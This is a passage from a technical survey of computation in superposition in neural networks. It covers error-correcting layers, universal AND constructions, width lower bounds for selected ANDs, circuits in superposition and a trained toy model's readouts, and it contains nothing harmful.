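The theorem holds if we change the example slightly so that feature 2 is also on when x_2 = 0. Both features are then on at (½, 0) but not at the points just below it. For a threshold on a continuous readout to separate these cases, no point where both features are on can have a lower reading than (½, 0). At (0, ½), feature 1 is off, but both features are on just to the right of it. By continuity, the reading at (0, ½) is at least as high as at (½, 0), so no threshold works.

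This counterexample relies on what happens exactly at a boundary, which can't arise with 0/1 features because they produce only finitely many activation vectors. The gap between "on" and "off" readings is always positive for such features, and a wide enough layer can compute any function of them. But the gap can be very small. In the polynomial layer with 3,721 dimensions and 20 active features, it is 1/61, so an error of 1/122 in a reading can flip a decision. A later layer could widen the gap to 1 by multiplying the readings by 61, but this would also multiply their errors by 61. With an ε-linear representation and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.8.

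### Computing an AND from accurate readings

According to Theorem 10, if two features are ε-linearly represented, two neurons are enough to make their AND and their OR readable with some error ε′. Each neuron reads one feature. The printed readout for the AND adds the two outputs and subtracts ¾, which gives about −¾, ¼ and 1¼ when zero, one and two features are on. This separates the cases but is off by about ¾ when neither feature is on. Halving the sum and subtracting ¼ instead reduces the error to at most ¼ + ε.

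Any linear function of the two feature values, even with a bias, is wrong by at least ¼ on at least one of the four inputs. Its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The correct answers sum to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, so the four errors must make up a difference of 1, and at least one is ¼ or more.

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* illustrates why such a coarse readout is inadequate for further computation. Suppose a later layer must compute how many of the statements "1 and 2 are on" and "3 and 4 are on" are true. Adding the two coarse readouts loses the information about whether the active features belong to the same pair. The sum is ½ both when features 1 and 2 are on, where the answer is 1, and when features 1 and 3 are on, where the answer is 0.

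Biases solve the problem. Let u be the sum of the two readings, which lies within 2ε of 0, 1 or 2. If ε is below ¼, then

(ReLU(u − 1 − 2ε) − ReLU(u − 2 + 2ε)) / (1 − 4ε)

is exactly 1 when both features are on and exactly 0 otherwise. This function is flat on both sides of its slope, so it removes the incoming errors completely. Hänni and colleagues leave it to the reader to find a layer whose output error is no larger than its input error, and these two neurons are one solution.

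However, giving every AND its own two neurons isn't superposition. If a layer computes more functions than it has neurons, the functions must share neurons, and their results then interfere.

### Bounds on entries and bounds on readings

When only one feature is on, the readings are a single column of M = BᵀA. An ε-linear representation without biases therefore requires every entry of M to be within ε of the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. Hänni and colleagues derive this condition and write it as ‖RΦ − Id‖ < ε, where the norm is the largest absolute entry. They add that feature directions can serve as their own readout directions if their overlaps are small enough, which is the tied readout under low coherence.

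The condition on entries is necessary but not sufficient, because interference from k active features can add up. In the polynomial layer, no off-diagonal entry exceeds 3/61, yet with 20 active features even the best bias leaves an error of up to 30/61. For an ε-linear representation without biases, the k largest positive off-diagonal entries in each row must sum to less than ε, and the k most negative must sum to more than −ε.

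The theorems about chained layers need the bound on whole readings. Definition 8 in Hänni and colleagues' paper requires that if an activation vector h has readings all within ε_in of a 0/1 feature vector z, the layer must produce activations whose readings are all within ε_out of the correct results. The vector h doesn't have to equal Az, the exact sum of feature directions. Deep networks need this freedom because a layer that computes with interference never outputs such an exact sum.

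### Why errors grow with depth

Suppose a layer reads all m features, each with an independent random error of typical size η, and writes the results in the next layer's directions. The next reading of feature i then contains all m errors, each multiplied by an entry from row i of M. Their sum has typical size η times the square root of the row's sum of squares. If M has ones on its diagonal, these sums of squares average at least m/d over the rows, by the rank inequality from earlier. Errors therefore grow by a factor of about √(m/d) per layer, whatever the directions. With 100 features per dimension, the factor is 10, so an error of 0.01 reaches 1 after two layers.

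Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, find the same growth in a network that holds many small circuits, only a few of which are active at a time. Active circuits leak into the inactive ones, whose weights are still present and carry the leaked signal back into the active circuits as noise in the next layer. Without suppression, the error grows per layer by the square root of the number of neurons in all the small circuits divided by the number in the network. An earlier version of the construction overlooked this noise, and its errors grew too large over several layers.

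The revised construction uses the flat part of the ReLU to suppress noise. It assumes that small errors leave an inactive circuit's neurons at zero, so noise can only pass through neurons that an active circuit is using. The error in active circuits then grows only like the square root of the number of layers, and the error in inactive circuits doesn't accumulate. A pair of neurons computing ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) can also suppress noise, since its output is flat below 0 and above 1. A later hand-built model in *Rotations in Superposition* spreads the signal marking a circuit as active over several such pairs, which makes it more resistant to noise.

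The returning noise first appears in the second layer, so it does not affect a toy model with a single computing layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of such models to imitate a later layer.

### An error-correction layer

Hänni and colleagues remove errors with a separate layer that re-encodes m stored features with less error. They prove in Lemma 7 that, for fixed k, such a layer exists if the incoming error is of order 1/√d and m is at most about d^1.5, both up to powers of log m. The outgoing error is smaller than the incoming error by a logarithmic factor. They give the construction in Theorem 21, in the appendix, which also allows k to grow as long as it stays below d^(1/3).

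The new code connects each feature to each neuron with probability 1/√(dk) and gives each connection a random sign. Each feature then connects to about √(d/k) neurons, and each neuron to about m/√(dk) features. Let C be the d × m matrix of these connections, with entries 0, 1 and −1. The layer first applies CBᵀ to its input, where Bᵀ reads the features from the old code and C writes them into the new one. CBᵀ is a single d × d matrix, so the network need not hold the m separate readings.

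If the readings were exact, each neuron would receive a whole number, namely the sum of the signs of the active features connected to it. For most neurons this is 0. In practice, a neuron also receives the errors in its m/√(dk) readings, each at most ε. Because the signs in C are random, these errors mostly cancel, and their total is of order

ε · √(m/√(dk)).

As long as this total stays below ⅓, rounding to the nearest whole number removes it. The function 3·ReLU(v − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(v − ⅔) is 0 up to v = ⅓ and 1 from v = ⅔ onward. Four shifted copies of this step form a staircase that maps any value within ⅓ of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 to exactly that number. Each staircase uses eight ReLUs, so the layer has 8d hidden neurons, and a second linear map combines them into d outputs.

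After rounding, the only remaining error is interference within the new code. To read a feature, the next layer averages the sign-corrected outputs of that feature's √(d/k) neurons. On average, about one of these neurons also belongs to another active feature, which shifts the reading by about √(k/d). This error doesn't depend on the incoming one, so it doesn't accumulate. The staircase can also fail if three or more active features share a neuron, because their sum may then lie beyond ±2. For k below d^(1/3), the expected number of such neurons in the whole layer is less than one.

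The rounding works only if ε is below order (dk)^(1/4)/√m. Theorem 21 requires a slightly stronger condition, ε < K·d^(1/4)/(√m·k^(1/4)), where K is a power of log d. If the incoming error is 1/√d and k is fixed, either condition limits m to order d^1.5, which explains the exponent in Lemma 7.

The logarithmic factors matter a lot at practical sizes. With a million dimensions and four active features, the typical incoming error is √(k/d) = 0.002. The largest of a million random errors is about five times the typical one, so for every neuron to round correctly, the typical error per neuron has to be below 1/15. That allows about 1,100 features per neuron and 2.2 million features in total, or about two per dimension, whereas d^1.5 is a billion. With 10,000 dimensions, the same calculation gives 2,200 features, which is fewer than the number of dimensions, so there is no superposition. A network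 could probably tolerate some neurons that round incorrectly, because each reading averages over many neurons, but the proof doesn't use this.

### Circuits of any depth

The network in Theorem 8 alternates correction layers with layers that compute ANDs of stored features. The theorem applies to any Boolean circuit with m gates per layer, at most two inputs per gate, and a depth L that is at most polynomial in m. A network of width about m^(2/3)k² (up to powers of log m) and depth 2L represents the circuit's outputs ε-linearly. This holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most k values are on in each layer of the circuit, including the input layer.

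The exponent ⅔ comes from solving the limit m = d^1.5 for d. The dependence on k comes partly from the AND layers, whose output error is about k/√d because up to k² pairs of features can be on together. Setting this error equal to the tolerance in Theorem 21 gives a width of order m^(2/3)k^(5/3), slightly less than the theorem states.

A probability is negligible here if it shrinks faster than any power of m as m grows. The proofs bound the probability that random weights fail on a given input, so the bound also holds for an input an attacker picks without seeing the weights. If k is fixed, there are only about m^k sparse inputs. Their failure probabilities add up to less than 1 once m is large, so some choice of weights works on every input, which is a uniform guarantee. If k grows like a power of m, there are too many inputs for this argument, and the proofs give only the typical-input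 guarantee.

The paper's short argument for Theorem 8 is incomplete, and Shi and colleagues describe it as "a proof sketch with draft supporting material". If some features feed into many gates, the AND layer requires splitting the circuit's connections into a small number of balanced groups. Hänni and colleagues say an induction shows this is possible but don't carry it out, and they only outline the error bounds for such circuits. The correction layer is easier to check because its main steps are the cancellation and rounding described above. Because the first version of *Circuits in Superposition* failed on error propagation, Theorem 8 deserves less confidence than Theorem 21 until someone writes out a full proof.

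### How these conditions compare with coherence

Low coherence is one way to obtain an ε-linear representation, and the correction layer produces it as a by-product. By Theorem 21, overlaps between the new feature directions are at most of order √(k/d), up to logarithmic factors, so the next layer can use a tied readout. If we ignore those factors, the assumption that k is below d^(1/3) keeps the coherence bound kμ below 1. The typical error of a reading is about k times smaller than this bound, because the active features rarely all overlap with the same absent one.

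But the definition doesn't require low coherence, because untied readout directions can compensate for overlaps between feature directions. Untying the readout doesn't avoid the k² scaling of a uniform guarantee, though, because Theorem 12 of Garg and colleagues applies to weak representation and therefore to ε-linear representation with ε below ½.

A computing layer also doesn't need the exact recovery that the ℓ1 theorems guarantee, provided that the errors it passes on are small enough for the next layer to correct. A coherence bound covers only one readout, so it can't show whether errors stay bounded over many layers. A network that corrects its errors should respond very little to small changes in its activations, and Hänni and colleagues cite plateaus in GPT-2's response to such changes as weak evidence of error correction.

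Hänni and colleagues' rounding step works only because the features are 0 or 1, so a neuron's correct input is always a whole number. The coherence guarantee for ℓ1 minimization covers arbitrary real values. If a feature measures something continuous, such as how positive a review is, a reading of 0.52 could be a true 0.52 or a distorted 0.5, and a staircase function cannot distinguish the two. Hänni and colleagues leave continuous features to future work.

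## Can a layer compute with superposed features without decoding them first?

Yes. Decoding m features produces m numbers, whether the decoder is ℓ1 minimization or a readout with one ReLU per feature, which needs m neurons. A layer with d neurons holds only d numbers, so if d is smaller than m, the layer has to compute with the features without decoding them first. Both decoders can therefore be inaccurate models of how the layer computes.

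A linear readout avoids this limit. As in the error-correction layer, the network can combine the readout Bᵀ and the d × m matrix W that acts on the readings into a single matrix WBᵀ, so it never has to compute the m readings themselves. The nonlinear step still has only d neurons, and later layers must be able to read the new features from those neurons' outputs.

### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

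Hänni and colleagues study a task they call the universal AND. Given m features with values 0 or 1, a layer must make the AND of every pair readable by a linear function with error below ε. The obvious solution uses one neuron, ReLU(z_i + z_j − 1), for each pair of features z_i and z_j, which takes about 500 billion neurons for a million features. Their construction needs far fewer because each neuron is used for many pairs. In its simplest version, each input feature has its own coordinate, so only the results are in superposition.

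Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read the AND of features i and j, we average the outputs of all neurons that connect to both.

A small example uses ten features, numbered 0 to 9, and 30 neurons, with one subset of features per neuron. The subsets form a known combinatorial arrangement called a Steiner quadruple system, rather than being chosen at random. They are {0, 1, 3, 4}, {0, 1, 2, 6}, {0, 2, 4, 7} and every subset formed by adding the same number to all members of one of these, modulo 10. Any two features then share exactly four neurons, and any three share exactly one. For example, features 0 and 1 share the neurons for {0, 1, 3, 4}, {0, 1, 2, 6}, {0, 1, 5, 9} and {0, 1, 7, 8}.

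| Active features | 0 AND 1 | Outputs of the four neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | true | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | true | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.25 |
| 0, 2, 3 | false | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | false | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 2, 3, 5 | false | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 |

The average output of the four neurons is at least 1 when features 0 and 1 are both on and at most 0.75 when they are not, as long as at most four features are active. The same holds for every other pair, so 30 neurons compute 45 ANDs. The readout can fail with five active features. If features 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7 are on, all four neurons output 1, the same as when only 0 and 1 are on.

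### The condition on overlaps

Write Γ(i, j) for the set of neurons that connect to both i and j, and Γ(i, j, l) for those that also connect to l. If i and j are both on, every neuron in Γ(i, j) outputs 1 plus the number of other active features in its subset. The reading is therefore exactly

1 + Σ_l |Γ(i, j, l)| / |Γ(i, j)|,

where the sum runs over the other active features. If only one of i and j is on, the reading is the sum without the 1. If neither is on, the first active feature in a neuron's subset only cancels the bias, so the reading is no larger than in the previous case. The reading is never too low, and the worst error comes from one feature of the pair together with k − 1 others. All errors are below ε if and only if

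|Γ(i, j, l_1)| + … + |Γ(i, j, l_{k−1})| < ε |Γ(i, j)|

for every pair i, j and every choice of k − 1 other features.

In place of the RIP, this layer requires that the neurons a pair of features shares far outnumber those the pair also shares with a third active feature. This condition depends on the layer's weights and involves counting neurons for three features at a time, whereas coherence compares two feature directions. Hänni and colleagues use a bound that is about k times looser, because they multiply the number of affected neurons by the largest output any of them could have.

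The ratios in the condition resemble coherence for the new features, the ANDs that the layer computes. If only features i and j are on, the layer outputs 1 on the neurons in Γ(i, j) and 0 elsewhere, and we can take this output vector as the direction of their AND. Reading out the AND of i and l from it gives |Γ(i, j, l)|/|Γ(i, l)|, an entry of the interference matrix for the computed ANDs. But the linear model h = Az doesn't hold exactly for these ANDs. If three features are on, a neuron connected to all of them outputs 2, whereas adding the directions of their three ANDs would give 3. The RIP and coherence theorems assume the linear model, so they don't apply directly.

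### How many neurons does this take?

If each of the d neurons connects to each feature with probability p, a pair of features shares about p²d neurons and a triple shares about p³d. The ratio of triple to pair overlap is therefore about p, so p has to be below about ε/(k − 1). p²d also has to be large enough that random variation doesn't push the ratio too high for any pair.

Theorem 1 of Hänni and colleagues sets p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons and each triple about log⁶m/√d. For fixed k, they conclude that on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough. This number grows only as a power of log m, even though the number of ANDs grows like m².

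The logarithms are large at realistic sizes. For a million features, log⁸m is about 1.3 billion, and with ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 130 billion neurons, or one for every four ANDs. Much of this comes from loose steps in the proof. The errors in the proof's separate cases are of order log²m/√d or less, so log⁴m/ε² neurons would be enough, or about 3.6 million if the constant is 1.

A direct calculation gives a much smaller number. Suppose that at most three features are active and a threshold only has to tell true ANDs from false ones. The readout for i and j can fail only if two other features satisfy |Γ(i, j, l)| + |Γ(i, j, l′)| ≥ |Γ(i, j)|. By a Chernoff bound, the probability of this is at most

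(1 − p²(1 − 2p)²)^d.

There are fewer than m⁴/4 ways to choose the two pairs. With p = ¼, the total failure probability drops below 1 at about 3,400 neurons, so some layer of that size separates true from false for all 500 billion ANDs on every input with up to three active features. The margin is narrow, because a pair shares only about 210 neurons and the readings for true and false can differ by as little as about 1/210. With about 31,000 neurons and p near 0.12, the same method brings the error of every reading down to ¼ after we subtract ¼ from each reading. For fixed k and ε, the required width grows like log m.

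ANDs of more than two features need a wider layer. For an AND of n features, Hänni and colleagues change the bias to −(n − 1) and average over the neurons connected to all n. If n − 1 of the features are on, each of the k − n + 1 other active features adds about p to the reading, so p must be below ε/(k − n + 1). The n features share only pⁿd neurons, so d must exceed ((k − n + 1)/ε)ⁿ. For ANDs of four features with k = 10 and ε = 0.1, d must exceed 24 million. Lemma 5 in the paper gives a width of order n/ε² up to logarithms, which is too small for this readout when n is above 2. The required width is still polylogarithmic in m if n, k and ε are fixed.

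### When the inputs are superposed too

A layer inside a network receives its inputs in superposition. In Theorem 2, Hänni and colleagues handle this by folding a tied readout into the weights, as in the product WBᵀ above. Each neuron then receives the readings of all pm features in its subset, including their errors. With random directions, each error has typical size √(k/d), and their sum has typical size

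√(pmk/d).

Since p is about 1/√d up to logarithms, this sum stays small only if d is at least of order (km)^(2/3). That agrees with the m^(2/3) in the paper's abstract, but Theorem 2 states a width of order √m/ε². The appendix derives the √m/ε² width from a theorem that, as printed, has a condition superposed inputs can't satisfy, so the paper doesn't establish √m for this construction.

Both widths turn out to be larger than necessary, because the layer doesn't have to read individual features even on paper. It can use random weights that have nothing to do with the feature directions. The reason is easiest to see for neurons that square their inputs, which is also where Hänni and colleagues start. Let w be a neuron's weight vector, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, so that the neuron outputs (w·h)². To read the AND of i and j, weight this output by (w·a_i)(w·a_j) and average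 over all neurons. The expected value is

(a_i·a_j)‖h‖² + 2(a_i·h)(a_j·h).

If the feature directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the first term is small. The second is close to 2z_i z_j, which is 2 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. Half the average is therefore the AND of the two features, plus a random error of order k/√d because the number of neurons is finite.

No neuron here adds up readings from a large set of features, so the number of features, m, affects the error only through logarithms. Corollary 4 in the paper states that m can be any fixed power of d. A layer with random weights, d inputs and d neurons can therefore represent the ANDs of d² or d³ superposed features, provided that few are active and d is large enough.

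Coherence matters here too, because the first term is as large as kμ and (a_i·h)(a_j·h) is the product of two tied readings. For ReLU neurons, Theorem 14 gives the error, up to logarithmic factors, as the largest of kμ, √k times the incoming readout error, and √(k/d). Low coherence among the input features therefore helps the layer compute with them, even though the layer never decodes them.

With a ReLU instead of the square, the readout uses only the sign of (w·a_i)(w·a_j). A neuron's output is larger on average when both features push it in the same direction than when they push it in opposite directions, so subtracting the outputs of the second group of neurons from those of the first gives the AND. By Theorem 3, a random layer with order 1/ε² neurons, up to powers of log m, can do this when each input has its own coordinate. With two active features and 10,000 neurons, a typical error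 is about 0.04, and the largest among 500 billion ANDs is about 0.3.

The short proof of Theorem 3 omits a complication in the ReLU version. The difference between the two groups shrinks roughly like 1/√k, because other active features obscure the pair's contribution. If we scale the readout so that a true AND gives 1 when ten features are on, it gives about 2.8 when only its own two features are on. Theorem 14 therefore assumes that all activation vectors have nearly the same length, and Corollary 15 removes this assumption by adding two layers that adjust the length.

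*Compressed Computation* (2025) observes that constructions for computation in superposition generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference. The Gaussian layer has no zero weights, so a single layer doesn't need sparse ones. Finding an AND with a linear probe is weak evidence that a network uses it, because a random layer already contains readable ANDs of all pairs without being trained to compute them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why probes can detect the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models. The exclusive-or is z_i + z_j − 2z_i z_j, so it is linearly readable wherever the two features and their AND are.

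The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on how we count its errors. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) derives sharp thresholds for one layer of threshold neurons that computes logical functions from random Gaussian feature directions, when the active features are random. The layer can need more dimensions to make the expected number of wrong outputs go to zero than to get all outputs right with high probability, because the outputs share readings and one rare misreading can make many of them wrong. For example, if one input in a thousand causes 2,000 wrong ANDs and the rest cause none, the layer averages two errors per input even though it gets every output right on 99.9 percent of inputs.

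### Why selecting particular ANDs costs more

A later layer usually needs particular ANDs in particular places. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that this requirement alone forces a network to be much wider. They consider a network design in which the parameters alone determine the task, and ask how many bits the parameters need to handle every task in a family.

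Take a fixed set of m′ pairs and let the task be to output their ANDs in a given order. There are m′! orders, and each needs different parameters. With B bits, the parameters can have at most 2^B settings, so B must be at least

log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′.

This holds for almost all tasks in the family, although a few may have shorter descriptions. If the network consists of a fixed number of d × d matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, it has order d² bits, so

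d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′).

Conversely, d neurons can compute at most order d²/log d features. Computing a million ANDs requires at least 18.5 million bits of parameters, or at least 1,520 neurons with one matrix of 8-bit weights. More matrices would reduce the number of neurons needed, because the argument sets a minimum for the total number of parameters, regardless of how many layers hold them.

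The proof doesn't depend on feature directions, activation functions or readouts, so the bound holds for any decoder. Allowing the network to be wrong on a fraction ε < ½ of test inputs changes the bound to the logarithm of ((1 − 2ε)m′)!, which has the same order. Adler and Shavit use m′ test inputs, each of which turns on exactly one selected pair. If the two active features were chosen at random instead, and m′ were much smaller than the number of possible pairs, they would rarely form a selected pair, and a network that always outputs zeros would nearly always be right.

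The layer with 3,400 neurons computes 500 billion ANDs using input weights that are 3.4 billion zeros and ones, far below the bound of about 19 trillion bits for that many outputs. This is possible because the universal AND is a single fixed task. The layer always makes all pairs readable, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs we want or where the results should go. That information is in the readout vectors, one for each AND, which aren't counted in the layer's width. Adler and Shavit describe the earlier model by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni as having only its neurons in superposition, with a separate coordinate for each input and output.

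Even if the ANDs may come out in any order, the network must still encode which m′ pairs to compute, and there are "m(m−1)/2 choose m′" possibilities. Specifying one takes order m′ log m bits when m′ is smaller than the number of pairs by a power of m. When m′ equals the number of pairs, there is only one possibility, so this version of the bound drops to zero.

The deep networks of Hänni and colleagues compute selected ANDs with a width of about m^(2/3), which satisfies the bound because it is more than √m.

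### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

For inputs with at most two active features, Adler and Shavit (ICLR 2026) give a network with order √m′ · log m′ neurons, which exceeds their lower bound by a factor of only √(log m′). The network's outputs are exact, so it can chain any number of these computations without accumulating errors. The main form of the result applies only when the number of active features is constant.

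The code assigns each feature a random set of about log m neurons, and an active feature adds 1 to each of them. The network reads a feature by averaging over its set. For most applications, where each input takes part in only a few ANDs, the network reserves a random set of neurons for each output, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. It sends both inputs of an AND to that set and applies a bias of −1, so that the neurons stay positive only if both inputs are on. It then averages over the set, writes the result into a new code and uses a threshold to remove the remaining noise. In the universal AND layer, by contrast, each input has a reusable set of neurons, and each pair uses the neurons where its two inputs' sets overlap.

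Inputs that take part in more than m′^(1/4) of the ANDs would cause too much interference in output channels, so the network handles them with input channels instead. It uses a third method for ANDs that combine one of these inputs with a less frequently used one. In every case, the running network uses only the d × d products of the reading and writing matrices.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) sets the capacity of about d^(3/2) from Hänni and colleagues beside this near-quadratic one, and connects the higher capacity to thresholding after each stage. The error-correction layer of the previous section also rounds its neurons' inputs, however, so another part of the explanation must be how many neurons represent each feature. Call that number r. An absent feature shares a neuron with a given active one with probability about r²/d, and its reading is then off by 1/r. When the next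 layer writes the features into a new code, each neuron receives about mr/d readings. If the connections have random signs, the variance of the total error is

(mr/d) · k · (r²/d) · (1/r²) = kmr/d².

This stays below a constant only if m is at most of order d²/(kr). Hänni and colleagues use r = √(d/k), which gives a limit of order d^(3/2)/√k. With r of order log m, the limit is close to d². Adler and Shavit use no negative signs, so the errors add up instead of cancelling, but this lowers the limit by only another factor of about log m.

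Small sets of neurons make some readings worse. If each set has r neurons, an overlap in a single neuron shifts a reading by 1/r. This is √(k/d) when r = √(d/k), and 1/log m when r = log m, or about 0.07 for a million features. Such errors are rare, and a threshold removes them. A condition that limits the largest overlap, as coherence does, would favour the larger sets, even though the smaller ones let a network compute more features.

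The construction scales poorly with k, the number of active inputs. The number of neurons grows by a further factor of order k2^k log m, and k2^k is already 10,240 at k = 10. In the deep networks of Hänni and colleagues, the width grows only like k². Which result gives the smaller network therefore depends on how sparse the features are, but neither paper's constants are tight enough to compute the crossover point.

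Some form of sparsity is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that a single layer computing m′ ANDs with substantially fewer than m′/log m′ neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture if it worked for all inputs, however many features were active. The conjecture is a widely used assumption about how long it takes to find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection.

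### Running many small networks inside one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends this idea from ANDs to small neural networks, or circuits, that can do arbitrary tasks. A large network contains T circuits, and only k are active on any given input. Each neuron of a circuit corresponds to several neurons of the large network, which also serve other circuits. Averaging over these neurons recovers the circuit neuron's value if few of the active circuits share them, as in the universal AND layer.

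The 2024 construction, the version that failed on error propagation, has two sources of noise. Read-in interference arises because the circuits' inputs occupy overlapping directions, and read-out interference arises because circuits share neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel require each circuit to tolerate random noise up to some fixed size at all its neurons. They find that read-in interference dominates and conclude that the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the circuits combined, up to logarithmic factors.

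*Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes this with stricter conditions. Each circuit has n neurons per layer, and the large network has d. The construction assumes that inactive circuits tolerate small errors and have activations of exactly zero, that k is much smaller than d/n, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. According to the post, tolerance of small errors is necessary, but more complicated constructions could do without the zero activations and uncorrelated weights.

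The large network holds S copies of each circuit neuron, and two different circuits share at most one of the S. An active circuit can then change another circuit's averaged input by at most 1/S of its own signal, and k active circuits by at most k/S. S therefore has to be much larger than k, which is the overlap condition of the universal AND layer again, with shared copies in place of shared triples. Larger S leaves room for fewer circuits. Each circuit uses up S(S − 1)/2 pairs of neurons in each group of d/n, and no two circuits may use the same pair, so

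T · S(S − 1) ≤ (d/n)(d/n − 1).

For typical errors, the noise condition follows from the leakage described earlier. The error that reaches inactive circuits is about √(kn/d), and its return through the weights of all T circuits multiplies it by about √(Tn/d). The returning error is the product,

√(kT) · n/d,

and it has to stay well below the signal. Because it accumulates over the layers, deeper circuits leave room for fewer of them. To keep the error small for every circuit on every input, the post estimates that kn√(T log T)/d must be small instead. Up to logarithms, this limits the number of circuits to

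T ≈ d²/(k²n²).

The T circuits have about Tn² weights per layer and the large network has d², so the number of parameters is again the limit, as in the bound by Adler and Shavit. According to the post, if the circuits' outputs only need to be stored, the number that fit into d dimensions can grow exponentially with d. These estimates of leading error terms treat errors from different inactive circuits as independent and roughly Gaussian, so they are less certain than the theorems about ANDs.

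A hand-built test in *Rotations in Superposition* shows how large the constants are. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in each of six layers if a bit marks the circuit as active. With n = 4 and d = 1,000, it was difficult to fit in about 500 circuits, which together have twice as many neurons as the large network. The pair-counting limit allows at most 11 copies of each neuron at that size. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors says the construction worked for T(n/d)² below 0.004. For this network, that limit corresponds to 250 circuits, which have 1,000 neurons in total and would fit without superposition.

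The quadratic growth only helps in wider networks. If the limit stays at 0.004, a network with 16,000 neurons could hold 64,000 such circuits, or 16 circuit neurons per network neuron. According to the post, active error correction might keep errors small for more layers but probably wouldn't make room for many more circuits.

The table lists the conditions. d is the number of neurons in a layer, and k is the number of active features or, in the last row, active circuits.

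| Model | Condition on the weights | Sparsity assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal AND with random subsets (Hänni and colleagues) | The neurons a pair shares with k − 1 further features total less than ε times those the pair shares | At most k active, k fixed | Every pairwise AND within ε on every allowed input |
| Universal AND with Gaussian weights (Hänni and colleagues) | Independent random weights, input directions with small kμ, activations of nearly constant length | At most k active, k fixed | Every pairwise AND with an error of order k/√d up to logarithms, with high probability over the weights |
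| One threshold layer (Li and colleagues) | Random Gaussian feature directions | Random sparse 0/1 inputs | Sharp limits on d, which differ between the expected number of errors and the chance of any error |
| Lower bound for selected ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | Fixed number of d × d matrices, fixed number of bits per weight | Holds even with two active features | No design with fewer than order √(m′ log m′) neurons handles every task in the family |
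| Construction for selected ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | About log m neurons per feature, with a threshold after each stage | Two active, or k at a further cost of order k2^k log m | Exact results through any number of layers |
| Many small networks (*Circuits in Superposition 2*) | Two circuits share at most one of S copies of a neuron, and inactive circuits suppress small errors | k of T circuits active, k much smaller than d/n | Estimated typical errors are small if √(kT)·n/d is small, and worst-case errors if kn√(T log T)/d is small |

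## Which readouts do trained networks learn?

Researchers have analyzed one small trained network in detail. It assigns each feature a set of neurons and reads the features with a linear map close to the least-squares decoder. Whether training leads to such a solution depends on the loss. The evidence for language models is less direct and consists mostly of overlaps between estimated feature directions, which don't show how the next layer reads the features.

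### An apparent case of shared neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input feature. Most features are zero on a given input, and the others take random values between −1 and 1. The naive solution computes 50 of the functions exactly, with one neuron each, and outputs zero for the rest. An output left at zero has an average squared error of 1/6 when its feature is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached an average error of about 0.06 and treated all features alike, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

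Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The original network gives each feature a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space and uses a tied readout for the outputs. The target for each feature is x_i + ReLU(x_i), and a residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons unchanged, is meant to supply the x_i. But a tied readout of Ax gives AᵀAx instead of x, and random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. To hit the target, the neurons therefore have to produce

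ReLU(x) + (I − AᵀA)x.

The matrix I − AᵀA mixes the features, which the designers hadn't intended to be part of the task. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with mixing matrices of different magnitudes. For small magnitudes, the loss fell almost in proportion to the magnitude, and without mixing the network no longer beat the naive solution. When they removed the mixing partway through training, the loss immediately rose to the naive level or above, so the mixing hadn't just helped training find a good solution to the ReLU task.

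### Why the loss decides whether neurons are shared

A short calculation explains why squared error gives the network no reason to share neurons. Consider inputs with a single active feature whose value is positive. Let a_i be the hidden activations that feature i produces at value 1, and let b_i be its row of output weights. The outputs are then given by the interference matrix M = BᵀA, which has rank at most 50. Suppose that every feature's own output is s times the correct value. By the rank inequality from earlier, the squared interference that an active feature causes in the other 99 outputs then averages at least s². The total squared error, relative to the feature's squared value, is at least

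(1 − s)² + s²,

which is smallest at s = ½, where it equals ½. The naive solution also averages ½, because its error is 0 for half the features and 1 for the other half. Sharing neurons can at best tie with it on these inputs, and it risks extra errors when several features are active.

The mixing matrix changes this limit. It makes the target larger in some output directions and smaller in others, so a network with 50 neurons can ignore the smaller ones with little added error. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the learned neuron directions lie mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors with the matrix's top 50 eigenvalues.

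The limit also changes if the loss penalizes large errors more heavily. With the fourth power of the error, and with interference spread evenly over the other 99 outputs, the loss becomes

(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99.

This is smallest at s ≈ 0.82, where it is about 90 times lower than the naive solution's ½. Many small errors now carry a much smaller penalty than one large one.

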